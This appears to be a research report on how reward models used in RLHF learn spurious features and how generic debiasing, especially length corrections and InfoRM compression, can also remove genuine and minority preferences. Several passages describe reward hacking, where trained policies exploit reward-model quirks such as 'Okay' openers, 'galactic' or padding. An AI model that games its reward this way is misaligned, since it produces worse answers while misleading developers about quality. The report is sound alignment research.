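# How generic debiasing of reward models removes minority preferences and partly genuine features

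## Reward models and the general rules for removing unnamed biases

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rely on human choices because much of what an assistant writes can't be checked against a right answer. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the method, gives the examples of picking the better poem or the kinder tone. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers now mostly train on the result of the check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that preference reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling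 and fiction, because they can encode qualities that are hard to write down.

Reward models also encode things nobody intended. If raters tended to choose longer answers, the model scores longer answers higher, whether or not length was the reason for the choice. Developers can correct such a bias once they know about it. To remove biases they do not know about, some developers use general rules about what real preferences look like, but those rules can also remove things that people want.

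### From choices to scores to behaviour

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which one a rater chose. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

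A reward model easily learns accidental patterns in its data, because the formula used to fit it has no term for why the raters chose as they did. For example, if the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs and the model has no other information, the best fit scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

Developers then train the policy, the language model that produces the answers, to score highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that model, and β sets how heavily the move is penalised. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. If β is 0.1 and the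 starting model writes long and short answers equally often, the long answer's lead of 0.41 points becomes a factor of about 58. The trained policy then writes the long answer 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

The same amplification occurs in real training runs. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write replies in counselling conversations, using a reward model fitted to the judgements of clinical psychologists. The reward score kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A second policy, trained to write short stories, was putting the word "galactic" into nearly all of them by the end, whatever the prompt. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up while the answers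 stay the same or get worse.

### Biases nobody listed

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for biases that, like "galactic", no developer would have put on a checklist. A language model proposes a feature, other models rewrite answers to change that feature and little else, and the search keeps features that raise the reward while a separate AI judge rates the answers lower. The search found that a leading open reward model from the company Skywork gives higher rewards to answers with triple spaces between words. It found this by chance, because one sampled answer contained a typo.

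Some biases come to light only after release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators eventually traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Other biases come from the language model that a reward model is built on, not from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such inherited value biases in a study of ten open reward models.

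Retraining a reward model to correct its known faults does not remove every fault. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs aimed at the exploits they had found to an original set of about 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Policy training against it followed the same rise and fall, with mostly different exploits. Their remedy still targets named habits. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's answers and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. This raised the final counselling score from 3.37 to 3.80, which makes it a serious alternative to any general rule. But it can only penalise habits that have already appeared, and it depends on the language model's judgement of what is undesirable.

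Tools that search the preference data can also miss biases. *UNMASK* (2026) recovers the known length and formatting biases from a benchmark without being told to look for them. But in the part of the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following, none of its 95 candidate features held up, and the method cannot distinguish data with no surface bias from data with a bias that its vocabulary cannot express. Methods for removing biases lag behind methods for finding them, because existing methods for editing a finished reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance, according to *BiasReducer* (2026). All these limits make a rule that needs no list of biases attractive.

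An advantage of a list of named biases over a general rule is that people can review each item and make exceptions. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the creature words, they classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Spurious, genuine and partly genuine features

Here, a feature is any measurable property of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true reward does not, on average, depend on it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. Triple spacing is a clear example. A genuine feature, such as the correct total at the end of a sum, predicts choices because people value it.

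Length is a partly genuine feature. It predicts people's choices partly because they value it, or value what comes with it, and partly by accident. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as the standard mixed case. Length contributes directly to quality because a comprehensive answer takes room, but it also often comes with hedging, padding and sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear). Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of it.

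Correcting for such features can go too far and remove real preference signal along with the bias. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A developer may subtract too much of a spurious feature, which a smaller correction fixes. The feature may instead have carried real information, in which case rescaling the correction generally does not fix the problem.

Partly genuine features are also likely to be the ones that developers most urgently need to address. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on policies whose rewards come from written criteria. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 of training, depending on the bias, and began sooner for biases that more often accompanied real success at the task. The policy finds those first because good answers already contain them. Applying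 this result to preference reward models assumes that they behave the same way.

More preference pairs will not necessarily separate the two parts. Suppose that in every pair the longer answer is also the more thorough one. A model that scores length and a model that scores thoroughness then fit the data equally well. A million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them, so choosing between them requires something other than the data. Lamparth and colleagues make this point generally: many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

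### Three debiasing priors

A debiasing prior is a general assumption about what real preferences look like. Developers build it into training to remove biases nobody has named. Three such priors are common, and each can fail differently.

The oldest idea is to choose the simplest function among those that fit the pairs about equally well, for example the one that uses the fewest features. This assumes that people judge answers by a few considerations, combined in a plain way, and that any more complex patterns in the fit are noise. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten concepts in ordinary language account for much of the preference signal across six widely studied datasets, and *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference data into a set of written principles. But one of the concepts in the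 first paper is a response in several paragraphs with headers, which is simple and could easily be incidental. Similarly, a word count is a far simpler function than any measure of thoroughness, so if both could explain the same choices, a developer following this rule would favour the word count.

Compression limits how much information about an answer reaches the score, which is different from limiting how complex the scoring function can be. Whether a proof is correct is a single bit that takes a lot of computation to find, while a simple weighted sum of a thousand word counts uses a lot of information. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places a narrow internal summary between the answer and its score, and trains it to predict the rater's choice while keeping as little else about the answer as possible (an information bottleneck). This assumes that whatever does little to predict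 choices in the data has little to do with what people want. In the paper's simulations, a larger model stood in for the human raters. Training against an ordinary reward model eventually lowered the larger model's score, while training against InfoRM kept raising it. However, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that InfoRM and two other reward models designed for robustness all learned to favour answers containing the word "AI" when the preference data was biased towards them. This would be expected if the word predicted the labels well, since a compressed summary keeps good predictors. The summary can also drop a real quality that seldom decides which answer raters prefer, because keeping it would barely improve the predictions.

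The invariance rule comes from a problem in image recognition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It learns to label green landscapes as cows, and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand on pasture and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue, while the animal's shape identifies cows in both. Applied to preferences, the rule keeps only features that predict choices in the same way across datasets, raters or kinds of prompt. It assumes that what people value stays the same across these sources, while accidental correlations vary.

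For unnamed biases, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each rater as a source and keeps the factors that every rater's judgements depend on. The proof that this recovers the genuine factors assumes that every rater responds to all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor sways every rater. When these assumptions fail, the method keeps biases that all the raters share and discards genuine qualities that only some of them care about.

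The same difficulty arises when a feature's effect varies between kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that turning an answer into a list raised the Skywork model's score by 2.30 points on average when the user wanted a how-to guide, and by 0.02, effectively nothing, across a broad mixture of prompts. A rule that required the same effect for every kind of prompt would treat this difference as a fault. The figures don't measure users' preferences, but a person repairing a tap may well want numbered steps.

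### When a removal counts as wrong

Preference labels include accidental preferences, so judging whether a prior has removed too much requires a separate standard. This report uses endorsement. Removing a preference is wrong if the people who hold it would still stand by it when asked directly. Nobody would defend a preference for triple spacing. Raters may reward an answer for agreeing with them, but few would say they want agreement when they are mistaken. A patient who chose the longer answer because it listed the side effects would defend that choice, so a correction that removed the reward for it would be wrong.

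One practical option is to ask people which features matter to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method in which people compare whole examples and also name the features that matter, so someone choosing mushrooms can reveal that colour and shape count and weight does not. But it matters a lot how abstract the question is. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven broad attributes, such as factuality and creativity, and had then scored 29,347 AI answers. Their relative priorities did not predict how much length counted in their scores. Their concrete requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. So "do you want the exceptions spelled out, even if the answer doubles in length?" is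 a better question than "do you value informative answers?"

The same study shows that the endorsement standard favors what people say they value over what they reward. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text measures of the attributes it did mention. Someone may reward tidy formatting for years but say they don't care about it when asked. Under the endorsement standard, removing that preference would count as harmless.

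Asking people directly settles less when groups disagree. Raters differ in how they weigh accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a choice between two answers collapses those differences into one label. Experts disagree too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical AI responses under a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the gaps to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than to noise. Each psychiatrist would presumably stand by their own ratings, so direct questions can establish that someone really held a deleted preference, but not how much weight it should have in a score that everyone shares. If one user in twenty wants every caveat and the rest want none, deleting the preference wrongs that user, while rewarding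 caveats for everybody makes the answers worse for the other nineteen.

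## Length corrections and answers that needed to be long

A length correction targets one feature that the developer has chosen and can count exactly, unlike a general debiasing rule. Length is still the best starting point because researchers have measured the effects of removing this partly genuine feature. If correcting for one known feature also removes real preferences, a general rule for features nobody has named is unlikely to do better.

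Raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always preferring the longer answer would match about 57% of the human labels in two large collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The extra length in the chosen answers is sometimes padding and sometimes useful detail.

### What subtracting length removes

Suppose that answers differ only in thoroughness t and padding v, which are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. Length is t + v. If the reward model is already perfect, its score is t. Its scores then correlate with length at 0.71 because thorough answers are longer, even though the model has no length bias.

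A developer who takes that correlation for a bias can fit the best straight line from length to reward and subtract it. The slope of the line is the covariance of reward and length (1) divided by the variance of length (2), or 1/2. The corrected reward is

t − (t + v)/2 = (t − v)/2

The correction works by the test of correlation with length, which is now exactly zero, but it also lowers the reward's correlation with thoroughness from 1 to 0.71. The corrected reward gives half as much credit for thoroughness as the original did, and it penalises padding, which had no effect on the original.

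Correcting for length does the most damage when answers differ in length mainly because some are more thorough. In this model, the corrected reward's correlation with thoroughness is the square root of padding's share of the variance in length. If thoroughness accounts for 80% of that variance and padding for the rest, the correlation is only 0.45.

The same problem arises when the reward model is biased to begin with. If the model scores answers as t + v/2, it rewards padding at half the rate it rewards thoroughness, and its scores correlate with thoroughness at 0.89. The fitted slope is then 3/4, and the corrected reward is (t − v)/4. Its correlation with thoroughness is again 0.71, so by this measure the correction has made the biased reward worse.

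A developer may still want it, because correlation over a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to what a policy will do. A policy can pad any answer, but it can make an answer more thorough only if it has more to say. Under the biased reward, a policy that has run out of useful material still gains by padding, while under the corrected reward it gains by cutting. Someone who fears padding more than missing detail can reasonably accept the weaker signal. (The bargain can have other costs: in a training run by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened answers but made the policy overconfident.)

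The corrected reward still ranks answers of equal length perfectly, because when t + v is fixed, the answer with more thoroughness must have less padding. It misranks answers only when their lengths differ, so a test that matches answers by length will miss the errors.

### Confounders and mediators

Whether subtraction is justified depends on why length predicts raters' choices. A stronger language model may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. Its strength is then a confounder, a common cause that makes length correlate with raters' choices even if no rater cares about length. Comparing answers from equally strong models removes this false association.

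Length can be a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Suppose someone asks for a full account of a tenancy rule. The model writes a longer answer, which has room for the exceptions, and the reader prefers it because it includes them. Holding length fixed blocks this real effect, because the model could then include the exceptions only by cutting something else.

Researchers who correct for length have made both assumptions. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper, attributes the bias to the confounding effect of certain features and routes those features to a separate part of the reward model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call length an undesirable mediator and deliberately remove its effect. They correct a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions. Their method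 fits a logistic regression with terms for the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

There was good reason to correct for length. One GPT-4 model's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. For ranking whole systems, the gain seems to have outweighed whatever the correction discarded. But a reward model has to score individual answers, and a ranking that averages over hundreds of instructions can be right overall while being wrong about many of them.

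*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) questions whether the equal-length comparison has a clear meaning, because the expected length of many answers is ill-defined. It also reports that changing only the length requested from one model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

Length affects quality both directly and through what comes with it, and a regression slope combines these effects. Separating them requires an experiment, or assumptions that preference data can't support. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, come closer to an experiment by constructing some training pairs with similar content and different lengths, and others with different content and similar lengths. They report less length bias and more concise policies. In principle, this targets the bias better than subtraction does, because it trains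 the reward model not to reward extra words that add no content, while still allowing it to reward the exceptions to the tenancy rule. This depends on the rewritten answers keeping their content.

### What two corrections cost on WebGPT

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the loss most directly, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models from the open language model Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared an uncorrected model with two published corrections and an adaptive method of their own.

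One published correction, length balancing from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), changes the data so that the differences in length between chosen and rejected answers are symmetric, in bins of 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The chosen answer is then 30 tokens longer as often as it is 30 tokens shorter.

The other, *ODIN* (2024), changes the reward model. It adds two scoring outputs, called heads, to the same internal representation and trains their sum to predict raters' choices. One penalty pushes the length head's scores to correlate with length and reduces that correlation in the quality head's scores. A second penalty keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

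| Result on WebGPT | Uncorrected | Length-balanced data | *ODIN* | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Failures where raters chose the longer answer | 19% | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Failures where raters chose the shorter answer | 64% | 37% | 39% | 47% |

Both published corrections removed the correlation with length, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call those pairs length-sensitive and the rest length-neutral, and conclude that the corrections suppress length where it legitimately matters.

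The groups are split only by whether the longer or shorter answer won, although their names suggest two kinds of question. A reward model that favors length will do well when the longer answer won and badly when it lost. Removing that bias must raise failures where the longer answer won and lower them where it lost, even if raters were wrong every time they chose the longer answer. Part of the jump from 19% to 45% therefore follows from how the groups were defined.

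Overall accuracy doesn't depend on the split, and it fell by 3.2 points with balanced data and 4.3 points with ODIN. But the test labels come from the same kind of raters as the training labels, so if raters sometimes picked an answer because it looked substantial, a model that rightly ignores looks will lose accuracy. The uncorrected model's failure rates imply that the longer answer won about 59% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would score about 59%. The uncorrected model scores about three points higher than that. The corrected models score about 59% or slightly below, but their scores have to come mostly from content.

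The corrections may also have overshot. After correction, the models failed more often where the longer answer had won (44% and 45%) than where the shorter one had (37% and 39%), and their scores correlated slightly negatively with length. A mild preference for short answers would produce both results, although the failure rates may differ only because one group is harder than the other.

The loss in accuracy varies widely. In ODIN's own test, on a different set of human-labelled conversations, overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where the chosen answer was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where it was shorter. In four further tests by Bu and colleagues, with other data or other base models, the two corrections always lowered accuracy, by between 0.1 points on general dialogue and 6.5 points on technical questions from Stack Exchange. *A Long Way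 to Go* had already found few approaches that both reduced the correlation with length and kept good accuracy.

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and asked GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The uncorrected policy averaged 261 tokens per answer, the balanced-data policy 125, the ODIN policy 206 and the adaptive one 228.

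| Wins and losses against the uncorrected policy | Length-balanced data | *ODIN* | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 25% won, 45% lost | 28% won, 31% lost | 37% won, 28% lost |
| Raters had chosen the longer answer | 20% won, 56% lost | 26% won, 40% lost | 40% won, 30% lost |
| Raters had chosen the shorter answer | 30% won, 34% lost | 30% won, 22% lost | 34% won, 26% lost |

ODIN's policy lost on prompts where people had earlier preferred the longer answer and won on the others, which fits the idea that some questions need longer answers. In one respect this is better evidence than the failure rates, because GPT-4o was judging new answers and the result doesn't follow automatically from how the groups were defined.

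But language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, as Dubois and colleagues showed, and that alone could explain why 125-token answers lost to 261-token ones. It explains ODIN's mixed results less well, since the same judge scored both groups. The samples may also be very small. Every percentage in the two groups is even, as it would be with 50 prompts in each. If so, ODIN won on the second group by 15 prompts to 11, which could easily be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the balanced-data policy's loss on the first group, by 28 prompts to 10.

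Shorter answers sometimes win. In *A Long Way to Go*, balancing the data for Stack Exchange questions produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the model it started from, and these answers were preferred in the evaluation. In a study for ODIN, eight college students compared policies and favoured the ones trained with ODIN. But the policies were matched on average length, so the study mostly tested comparisons that a length correction leaves intact. It was unlikely to show whether ODIN undervalues answers that needed to be longer.

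These experiments show that uniform corrections remove something that predicts human choices, and remove more of it on some data than on others. None of them asked raters whether they would stand by their choice of the longer answer, so the share of it that people would endorse is still unmeasured.

### Letting the prompt decide

The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues starts from the observation that a request to explain something "like I'm five" usually calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. It keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third:

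1. The quality head scores the prompt and answer, under a penalty for correlating with length.
2. The length head also scores the prompt and answer, under a penalty for failing to correlate with length.
3. The third head reads only the prompt, and outputs a weight for how much length should count.
4. The final score is the quality score plus the weight times the length score.

Training fits the final score to raters' choices, and also fits each of the quality and length heads to those choices on its own. Unlike ODIN, the method keeps the length head when it trains the policy.

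Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, and a long answer has scores of 0.9 and 1.0. If the length weight for the prompt is 0.5, the long answer wins by 1.4 to 1.1. If the weight is 0.05, the short answer wins by 1.01 to 0.95. ODIN would choose the short answer both times.

Bu and colleagues checked whether the weight follows human preferences, using questions from four online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed between the two versions. The adaptive model's dependence on length varied across the forums roughly as human ratings did. The uncorrected model depended heavily on length on every forum, and ODIN depended on it much less.

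On WebGPT the adaptive method was also the most accurate, one point ahead of the uncorrected model. In the four further tests, it beat the uncorrected model only once, by 1.7 points on general dialogue, and fell behind it three times, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It beat both uniform corrections in all four. Adapting to the prompt therefore seems to recover most of what a uniform correction loses, but it seldom improves on making no correction, at least when accuracy is measured by agreement with raters.

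Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, later used the adaptive method as a baseline. They trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The adaptive method scored 63.9, compared with 63.3 for an open Skywork reward model with no added length correction and 61.4 for a plain length penalty. Their own method scored 66.2. It makes it hard to tell which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation.

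Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail because they remove only linear relationships with length, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the worked example, if thoroughness and padding follow normal distributions, subtracting the linear trend already makes the reward completely independent of length, and just as much thoroughness is lost. Their own correction was also fairly mild. On a separate benchmark, it lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.53 to 0.47, which was still the lowest of any method they tried. The best-performing policy therefore came from a reward model that still gave higher scores to longer answers.

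A weight that depends on the prompt has two weaknesses. It is learned from the same labels as the rest of the reward model, so if raters reward padding in legal questions, the third head will learn to favor padding there. And because that head's only input is the prompt, it gives the same weight whether the prompt comes from an expert who wants one line or a beginner who wants a page. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, deals with part of this by training the reward model to separate preferences about meaning from explicit requirements about length. This helps when a user asks for 100 words, but most users don't say how long an answer should be.

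### Information content and the rest

The experiments so far treat length as a single quantity. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ask what in a longer answer makes it win. They assume that an answer's judged quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine.

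They tested the idea by having GPT-4 answer the same questions in different styles and judge each version against an ordinary answer. Repeating the ordinary answer three times added length but no information, and the result lost to the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details lost too. When the instructions changed only the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Length therefore mattered mainly because longer answers usually contained more information.

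This supports the view that part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, and Lamparth and colleagues cite it as such. But it is a limited guide to correcting reward models. The judge in these tests was GPT-4, not people or a trained reward model. More importantly, entropy counts all information alike, so irrelevant or invented details raise it just as useful ones do. The unrelated details in the losing answers had about as much information mass as the ordinary answers, so Hu and colleagues had to attribute the loss to desirability.

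One of their own cases shows that extra information can be unwanted. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote an essay of well over 500 words and another wrote a much shorter reply. GPT-4 preferred the essay, and a human preferred the short reply. The essay presumably contained more information, so a reward model that removed the effect of repetition but kept every other effect of length would still have scored the essay higher.

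For evaluation, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids subtracting anything and would rank every pair in the worked example correctly. But it doesn't determine whether a 600-word answer should beat a 200-word one, and a reward model has to make such comparisons constantly because a policy's answers vary in length.

### Reward models that now penalise length

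Developers have been correcting for length for several years, and some reward models now favour short answers too much. One reason may be that the usual measures of success do not show when a correction has gone too far. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ranked 50 answers per prompt with reward models trained under increasingly strong regularisation against spurious features. Shorter answers ranked higher as the regularisation got stronger, which the paper presents as a reduction in length bias. The same trend would appear if a model had gone past neutral and started to penalise length.

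Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for that dislike directly. For each grade-school mathematics problem in a set, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). They measured how often five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. A model that scored only correctness would do equally well with either version.

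| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred to the wrong one | Verbose correct answer preferred to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model was biased toward longer solutions. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, and it picked the correct one mainly when that was also the longest. The four newer models had the opposite bias. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points, to near chance, when the correct solution became wordier. Fein and colleagues connect this with the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to eliminate a preference for verbosity.

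That explanation is plausible but unproven, since nobody compared the same model with and without the curation. These answers also did not need to be long. A language model had rewritten complete solutions under an instruction to make them two or three times longer, so a reader might well prefer the concise version. But no reader would endorse choosing a wrong answer over a right one because the right one is wordy. The experiment shows length outweighing correctness, but it does not show how these models treat an answer whose extra words are useful.

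On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, scores from the Skywork Llama model and the AllenAI model still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37. A reward model can thus penalise length in mathematics and reward it elsewhere, so a single average for its length bias would not describe either effect.

Fein and colleagues repaired much of the damage by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates wordy correct solutions from concise ones, and deleting it. The AllenAI model's accuracy with wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones stayed near 82%. The same method removed the older model's preference for length, though the model then performed at about chance. Deleting the direction can remove a bias against long answers as readily as a bias toward them, which a length penalty can't do. It also lowered the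 AllenAI model's accuracy on RewardBench2 by 1.9 points.

A length correction can remove too much reward if it assumes the wrong relationship between length and reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that the scores of an uncorrected reward model stop rising much with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. A straight line fitted to those scores keeps rising, so subtracting it takes more reward from long answers than they gained from their length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* avoids this by training a small model to learn the shape of the relationship before removing it. But a curve fitted to the combined effect of thoroughness and padding will still remove some of the reward for both.

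Overshooting can also happen during policy training, even when the reward looks harmless. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a case that used problems with checkable answers and no reward model. A correct solution scored 1 if it was no longer than the median correct solution to that problem and 0.5 if it was longer, and an incorrect one scored 0. Correct solutions always scored higher than incorrect ones, but the training method compares each solution with the average of its group. Suppose the policy writes ten solutions and eight are correct, four short and four long. The average reward is 0.6, so the long correct solutions fall below it and training makes them less likely. If half the correct solutions count as short, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct.

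Much of the length was unnecessary. In the same report, a version of the model with shorter answers scored 57.3% on a broad knowledge test using 843 tokens, while the released model scored 56.1% using 5,590. But the penalty applied to every correct derivation over the limit, including any that needed the extra length. The proposed fix sets the training signal for a correct solution to zero whenever it would be negative, which stops penalizing long correct solutions while still rewarding short ones.

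## Compression and qualities that are rarely present

Unlike a length correction, compression doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand. But along with accidental features, it can remove real qualities that seldom decide which response people prefer. How rare a quality has to be before compression removes it depends on the method and its strength.

### How InfoRM compresses an answer

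The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, measures in bits both how much information a summary retains about its source and how much it provides about what is being predicted. Both quantities are mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An evenly split choice between two answers carries one bit of uncertainty. A clue that predicts the choice correctly 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.71 bits of information.

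InfoRM, the reward model that Miao and colleagues built on this idea, aims to maximise

I(S;Y) − β × I(X;S|Y)

Here X is the pair of answers, Y is the rater's choice and S is the internal summary from which the model computes its scores. The first term is the information the summary gives about the choice, and the second is any other information it contains about the answers. The weight β sets the penalty on that extra information and is unrelated to the β in policy training.

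Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM's training uses a bound on them:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 numbers.
2. The summary is a random draw of those 128 numbers.
3. A small network turns the summary into a score.
4. The two scores in a preference pair enter the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which stands in for the first term.
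5. For each answer, the loss adds β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution in step 1 and a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Compression happens in the fifth step. If the model outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer, that number is pure noise and its divergence is zero. For the number to carry information, the mean has to move away from 0 or the standard deviation has to shrink, and either change increases the divergence. For instance, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a divergence of 3.3 bits.

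The bound also extends the penalty to information that predicts the choice, which the original objective does not penalize. The version used for training penalizes every bit in the summary equally, so a bit is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Results, and the effect of stronger compression

Miao and colleagues trained policies with InfoRM and with an ordinary reward model, using a large set of human judgements published by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the results. On requests for help, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of the comparisons and lost 12.0%. It still won 49.0% and lost 19.5% when the ordinary model's policy was trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts, InfoRM's policy won 70.4% and lost 11.6% against the ordinary model's policy trained without that penalty. In the simulations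 with an artificial rater, InfoRM also stayed stable after the experimenters reversed a quarter of the labels.

Policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that compression filters out what people don't care about, reasoning that people care about detail but not length itself. However, they measured only the length of the answers and not how much detail they contained. Encouragingly, some of their published examples show InfoRM's policy including information that rival policies left out, but a few examples can't establish how often that happens.

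The reward models' own accuracy changed less. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* and tested it on four language models. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench rose from 77.3% to 78.5%. On the two test sets that resembled the training data, it fell from 74.7% to 74.4% and from 73.6% to 73.2%.

We can learn almost nothing about rare qualities from differences this small. Suppose a quality matters in 1% of pairs, and in 95% of those pairs, raters choose the answer that has it. A reward model that lost the quality entirely would be right on only about half of those pairs, which would lower its overall accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. The small declines on Qwen could therefore reflect the complete loss of such a quality, or they could be noise.

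The strength of compression, set by β, matters a great deal. The 2024 experiments considered β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.1, the strongest compression, produced the best policy. In the 2025 experiments, reward hacking emerged late in training when β was below 0.1 and disappeared at 0.1 and above. Miao and colleagues recommend going no higher than 0.1, to avoid losing useful information about preferences, but they did not measure what information would be lost.

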